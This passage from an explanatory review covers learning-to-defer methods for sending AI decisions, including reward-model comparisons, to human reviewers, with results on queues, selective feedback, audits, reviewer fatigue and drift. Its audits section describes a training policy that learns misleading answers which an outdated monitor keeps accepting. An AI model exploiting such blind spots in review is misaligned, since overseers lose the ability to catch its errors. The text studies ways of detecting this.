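The table assumes that no more cases will arrive. During a run, each case added to the queue also delays those that join after it, so the thresholds should usually be higher. Saketos and colleagues prove that the benefit needed to justify deferring a case never falls as the queue grows.

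### Learning only from deferred cases

Applying this rule requires the system's chance of error at each confidence level, which Saketos and colleagues assume it has to learn from reviews. When the system accepts an answer without review, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, a problem known as selective feedback.

Suppose a reward model is right on 60% of comparisons at some confidence level, and deferral is worthwhile when the model's accuracy is below 70%, as in the table above when two cases are waiting. The router estimates accuracy as the share of past reviews that found the reward model right. The first review has a 60% chance of finding it right. If it does, the estimate is 100%, so the router stops deferring at that level and gets no further reviews to correct the estimate. An underestimate corrects itself, because the router keeps deferring and collecting reviews.

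Saketos and colleagues counter this with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. It is the smallest value of q for which

n × KL(observed accuracy, q) ≤ log T + log log T

where n is the number of reviews at that confidence level, T is the total number of cases in the run, and KL measures how far apart the two accuracies are. For 100,000 cases, the right-hand side is about 14. If every review has found the reward model right, the estimate is e^(−14/n).

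| Reviews, all finding the reward model right | Pessimistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 100 | 87% |

A single lucky review no longer matters, since the router needs 40 right answers in a row before it accepts a case at the 70% threshold. But the router also requires extra reviews at levels where the reward model is reliable. If the model's true accuracy were 90%, the router would need about 120 reviews before it began accepting those cases.

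### Tests on exam questions

Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They simulated a queue with room for eight cases and used answer keys in place of human experts.

The table shows each method's regret over 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two main models. Regret is a method's extra loss compared with the best rule that could be chosen if the accuracy at every confidence level were already known. One unit equals the loss from one wrong answer.

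| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Pessimistic estimate, adjusted margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Average of past reviews | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Adjusted margin, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Gradual learning with forced random reviews | 531 | 1,460 | 679 |

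The adjusted version starts with a smaller margin for doubt and widens it as unreviewed cases accumulate, so the router eventually sends another case for review. This version did best in all three tests.

Averaging past reviews made the outcome depend heavily on luck. With another small model on competition mathematics, regret ranged from 11 in the best run to 10,658 in the worst, and the runs that deferred least tended to do worst.

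The rule that treats a model's confidence as its accuracy failed on the medical questions, where Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agreed. The learning methods had less to learn where confidence was more reliable. In one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the simple rule slightly beat the best learning method (102 against 115).

Tracking the queue mattered more when the experts were slow. When they could review every case at once, ignoring the queue did no harm. When they finished a case in only 20% of rounds, the methods that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time and had more than 200 times the regret of the best method.

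All these results assume that experts are always right. On the divisive pairs in the opening worked example, the reward model was right 60% of the time and the reviewer 55%. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 51% of those pairs. A router that treats the reviewer as correct will estimate the reward model's accuracy at 51% and predict that review will remove errors on the other 49%. Review will actually raise the error rate on these pairs from 40% to 45%. The queue rule would need the same correction for reviewers' mistakes as Chow's rule.

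### Random audits

The other remedy for selective feedback is to send some accepted cases to review at random. The last method in the table did this, with a probability that fell from 20% at the 100th case to 2% at the 10,000th. It beat averaging on medical questions but not on mathematics. These results are weak evidence against random review because the method also learned its deferral rule by slow trial and error.

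Audits have an important advantage in reinforcement learning because the pessimistic estimates assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, and a changing policy can make an old estimate wrong. Suppose 1,000 reviews at one level have found the reward model right 90% of the time, giving a pessimistic estimate of about 85%. If the policy then learns a new kind of misleading answer and true accuracy falls to 50%, a router with a 70% threshold will keep accepting these cases. The adjusted margin doesn't solve the problem, because after so many reviews it would take far longer than any training run to widen enough.

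Auditing 1% of the comparisons that the reward model kept in Xu and colleagues' largest run would take about 950 reviews, or 38 hours at the fact-checkers' pace. Reviewers would do about 125 audits for every ten batches. If a tenth of the kept comparisons were at the affected level, reviewers would find about six errors at that level in those 125 audits, instead of one.

Pessimistic estimates and audits can work together. The estimates direct reviews to confidence levels that have little evidence, and audits can detect changes at levels that seem well understood.

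### Cases that go out of date

Social media platforms had to ration human reviewers long before language model developers did. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically predict how harmful each post is and send reviewers the posts whose scores fall between two fixed cut-offs.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise these cut-offs for ignoring changes in the number of posts and reviewers. They also argue that the posts closest to the borderline are not always the most useful to review. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. The average harm is zero, and keeping or removing them all loses 0.5 units per post. In another type, 70% of posts do 10 units of harm and 30% do 10 units of good. These posts are harmful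 on average, so the system removes them all, which loses 3 units of good per post. Reviewing the second type is worth six times as much, but a rule based on average harm would favour the first.

Their rule multiplies this expected loss by the length of time people will keep viewing the post. It admits a post to review if the weighted result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long such posts take to review. The rule does not require a forecast of how many posts or reviewers there will be. Lykouris and Weng prove that its average regret grows at most with the square root of the longest viewing time, whereas relying only on AI or only on people can produce regret that grows in proportion to that time.

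Comparisons in reinforcement learning also go out of date as the policy changes. A team could drop each comparison from the queue after a few policy updates. It could keep comparisons longer if it also uses reviewers' verdicts to retrain the reward model.

Lykouris and Weng also deal with selective feedback. When the system has few labels for a type of post, their algorithm uses a high but plausible estimate of the loss from automatic decisions, which leads to more reviews. They show that this is not enough, because the calculation counts only the benefit to the post under review, and its label may also improve decisions on thousands of later posts. They therefore add a priority queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. The queue holds only one post at a time, so that learning does not use up all the reviewers' capacity.

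The same reasoning favours reviewing comparisons that represent a common but unfamiliar kind of response. But Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

### Reviewers who tire

A full queue can also make reviewers less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, introduced FALCON, a system that takes account of how many cases a reviewer has already judged. It assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

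accuracy during warm-up = start + (peak − start) × (reviews so far / reviews needed to reach the peak)²

accuracy after warm-up = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (reviews so far − midpoint)))

The constant k controls how steeply accuracy declines. With one set of values in the paper, the curve starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. In a session of 200 cases, it gives an accuracy of 94% after 50 reviews, 89% after 80, 73% after 100 and 56% after 120.

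FALCON decides whether to defer a case based on the case itself and the reviewer's workload, which rises by one with each deferral and does not change when the AI decides. Reviewers recover only between sessions. FALCON learns its deferral rule by reinforcement learning, with a point for every right decision and a penalty if the number of deferrals falls outside a set range. For the AI to decide about 40% of cases, for example, the range is 55% to 65% of cases deferred. The penalty grows during training until deferrals stay within the range.

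The curve limits how many cases are worth deferring. The expected number of correct human answers in a session of n reviews is the sum of the reviewer's accuracies from the first review to the nth. An extra review adds only the accuracy of the last review to this sum, even if it comes early in the day when the reviewer is fresh, because it makes all the later reviews slightly less accurate. If the reviewer will judge 120 cases, an extra deferral is therefore worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being right is below about 56%, even if the reviewer would get that case right 90% of the time.

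Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, tissue slides, microscope images of mouse bone and pictures labelled by emotion. Its accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best alternative's. For the everyday photographs, they also varied how quickly fatigue set in, and trained every system on the same fatigue pattern used in its test.

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best alternative |
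|---|---|---|
| Little fatigue | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage at equal coverage seems to come mainly from deferring more of the cases that the AI would get wrong, rather than from sparing tired reviewers. In the simulation, human accuracy depends on the number of earlier reviews but not on the case. With the same number of reviews in a session, people should therefore get the same number of cases right on average, whichever cases they receive and whenever they receive them. The other systems may have learned to choose cases badly because the reviewer's accuracy changed during training and they had no information about workload.

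No people took part in these tests. Zhang and colleagues simulated a reviewer of colon slides using one fatigue curve from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. Real reviewers can recover during a break, and a hard case may tire them more than an easy one. The timing and choice of deferrals would then matter more than in the simulation.

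### Changes during a working session

Reviewers' accuracy can also change with the time of day and over a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's own analysis of a public set of image labels found nine annotators who passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

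Mou and colleagues compared two ways of adapting to such changes. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier cases and takes as input whether the reviewer's last observed answer was right. The main test used simulated reviewers with accuracy curves based on three real annotators.

| Annotator | Ordinary deferral | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
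|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Both methods sent the reviewer more images when the reviewer's accuracy was higher. Unlike in FALCON's simulation, accuracy here depended on time and not on the number of reviews, so the timing of deferrals could affect the results.

The recurrent network's gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance. But the accuracy curves used in training came from those same answers, so the replay does not show that a person's accuracy would follow the same pattern on another day.

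Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern in advance. Removing the signal about the reviewer's past answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The signal helped more when a reviewer departed from the pattern, adding 0.58 points for annotator 454 during a temporary 15-point drop in accuracy.

This signal is also subject to selective feedback. If the router has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to that reviewer to check.

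For preference judgments, signs of fatigue would have to come from cases with known answers or from second reviews. If a tenth of a reviewer's cases were checks of this kind, a reviewer doing 25 cases an hour would complete about ten checks in a four-hour half-day. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would then mean one fewer right answer, which would be indistinguishable from chance. Across 20 reviewers, the same fall would reduce the number of right answers from 160 to 140 out of 200, which would be much clearer evidence that reviewers needed shorter sessions.
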